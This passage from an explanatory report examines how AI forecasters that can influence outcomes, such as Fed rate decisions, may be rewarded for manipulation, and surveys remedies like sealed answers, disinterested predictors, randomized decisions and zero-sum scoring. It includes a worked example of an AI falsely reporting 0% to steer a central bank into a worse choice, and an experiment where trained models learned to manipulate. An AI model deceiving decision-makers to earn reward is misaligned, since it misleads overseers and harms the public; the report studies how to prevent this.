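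But the AI can influence the odds, and the committee is easier to predict at some odds than at others, so including the odds gives the AI a reason to steer them. The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest answers when the forecaster can affect which condition comes about. If the odds are left out, the AI can still influence the committee's decision through them. Sealing the answers solves both problems, but it also removes the reward without the need for a reaction function. The main advantage of the reaction function is then that readers learn which facts matter to the committee.

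A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, so testing these forecasts is slow. Past meetings help, but in most of them the market odds and the economic data supported the same decision, so they provide little evidence of how the committee would respond if the two disagreed.

Developers could also leave rate decisions out of training. This would remove only eight Fed meetings a year from a set of 10,000 questions, but the benefit would also be small. A model could still learn from questions about other decision-makers that influence is rewarded, and the answers to questions about bond yields, mortgage rates and exchange rates also depend on the Fed. Excluding all economic questions would remove more of these opportunities to learn, but it would have taken about 17% of the data from one of the training sets described earlier, and the model would probably forecast the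 economy less well. Excluding rate decisions is more useful for saving them for sealed tests than as a safeguard.

### Training that ignores a forecast's effects

Developers can change what training rewards instead of choosing safer questions. Methods that treat outcomes as given tend to lead to self-consistent forecasts, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that when several exist, which one a model reaches depends on arbitrary details such as where training began. In the bank-run example, the model could settle on either 10% or 90%, and the method does not favour the forecast that lets the bank survive.

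*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it, update it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after it published a forecast. They may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, as ordinary facts about the world. Under this rule, developers could not publish several versions' forecasts for a few months and then keep the version with the best record.

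The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an event and predicts its effects. In the earlier example, it would estimate a 55% chance of a rise if 50% is published, and a 58% chance if 60% is published. Separate software then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication, here 57.1%. If there are several, the software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If there are none, it can publish the one that comes closest. It can also withhold any forecast that seems too dangerous.

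This addresses a worry raised in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), that even an AI built only to predict might choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to make. But someone still has to write the rules, and if a committee would follow either forecast, whoever chooses between 0% and 100% is in effect choosing the interest rate. A private developer has no authority to do that. Publishing both forecasts, or neither, would be easier to defend.

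The proposal is also largely untested. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous predictors would be unlikely under certain assumptions, but they specify requirements for the system rather than a finished design, and they leave cases where several predictors interact to future work. The predictor would also need to model how publication affects the committee, and there is little historical evidence of that effect. They suggest adding artificial examples of forecasts that influence outcomes. A model might learn from these that forecasts can have such influence, but not how strongly the Fed responds.

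*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a more direct correction. It keeps only the part of the Brier score that penalizes misreporting, which developers can estimate from repeated outcomes. If an AI forecasts 60% on ten occasions and the event happens seven times, the estimate is

(0.7 − 0.6)² − (0.7 × 0.3)/9 = −0.013

The estimate is correct on average, although it can be negative and a true penalty can't. It requires several outcomes with the same underlying probability, but each Fed meeting happens only once. Grouping different meetings together would let an AI score perfectly by always forecasting the average frequency of rate rises, even if it couldn't tell one meeting from another.

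### Advising on each option

A central bank may want an AI to forecast the results of its options, such as what inflation would be if it raised rates or held them. It can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, as with Sumner's conditional futures. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that manipulating the markets on rejected options therefore costs traders nothing after the decision.

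Chen and colleagues show how this can reward lying, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Their numbers also work for interest rates. Suppose existing forecasts give a 67% chance that inflation will return to target if the bank raises rates, and 40% if it holds. An AI agrees about holding but knows that the true figure for a rise is 33%. If it reports both figures honestly, the bank holds, and the AI gets no reward because it hasn't improved the forecast for holding. If it reports 33% for a rise but falsely reports 0% for holding, the bank raises rates, which is the worse option, and the AI is rewarded for improving on the existing forecast by 0.11 in Brier score.

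Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster. Chen and colleagues instead have the decision-maker choose at random, with some chance of picking each option, and divide the score by the chosen option's probability of being picked. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any.

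Suppose the bank has a 95% chance of taking the option that looks best and a 5% chance of taking the other. It multiplies the AI's score by about 1.05 if it takes the first and by 20 if it takes the second. On average, the AI earns the same score as if the bank could have tried both options, so it gains nothing by influencing the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

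A central bank would have good reasons to refuse. With eight meetings a year, a 5% chance means that about once every two and a half years it would set a rate it believes is wrong. The decision would surprise markets, and the bank would have to explain to the public that a random draw had raised their mortgage payments. A 1% chance would make this rarer, but the bank would then have to multiply the score by 100. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the most a decision-maker might have to pay forecasters grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. Hudson notes that in AI training, very small chances require very large amounts of data. Inflation also responds slowly to interest rates, so by the time a two-year forecast could be scored, the committee would have met about 16 more times.

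The bank could instead ask the AI to recommend an option and reward it according to the results. Chen and colleagues show that this can work without the bank making random choices. The bank would have to put a number on how much unemployment it would accept to lower inflation, which officials rarely do. It would also be training the AI to pursue particular economic outcomes, so any mistake in that number would become part of the AI's goal.

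Zero-sum scoring is the most promising alternative to random decisions. Hudson proves that if two or more forecasters are scored this way, and the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option, the decision-maker always chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. In the interest-rate example, a rival could report the true 40% chance for holding, and the bank would hold despite the first AI's lie. Hudson also proves that no other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at zero-sum scoring by accident.

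In an experiment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson deliberately gave models credit for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Models trained with an ordinary score forecast the outcome of the chosen action very accurately but became worse at forecasting the outcomes of the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. When two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed, it reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence did.

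These results come from a toy environment, and the theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two AI systems trained on similar data might make the same mistake about inflation, and then neither would correct the other. The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson gives the example of someone who asks about restaurants but not dishes, so the forecaster can still influence what they order. Similarly, "raise rates by 25 basis points" doesn't specify what the chair will say at the press conference, and a forecast of high inflation could change those remarks even if it didn't change the rate.
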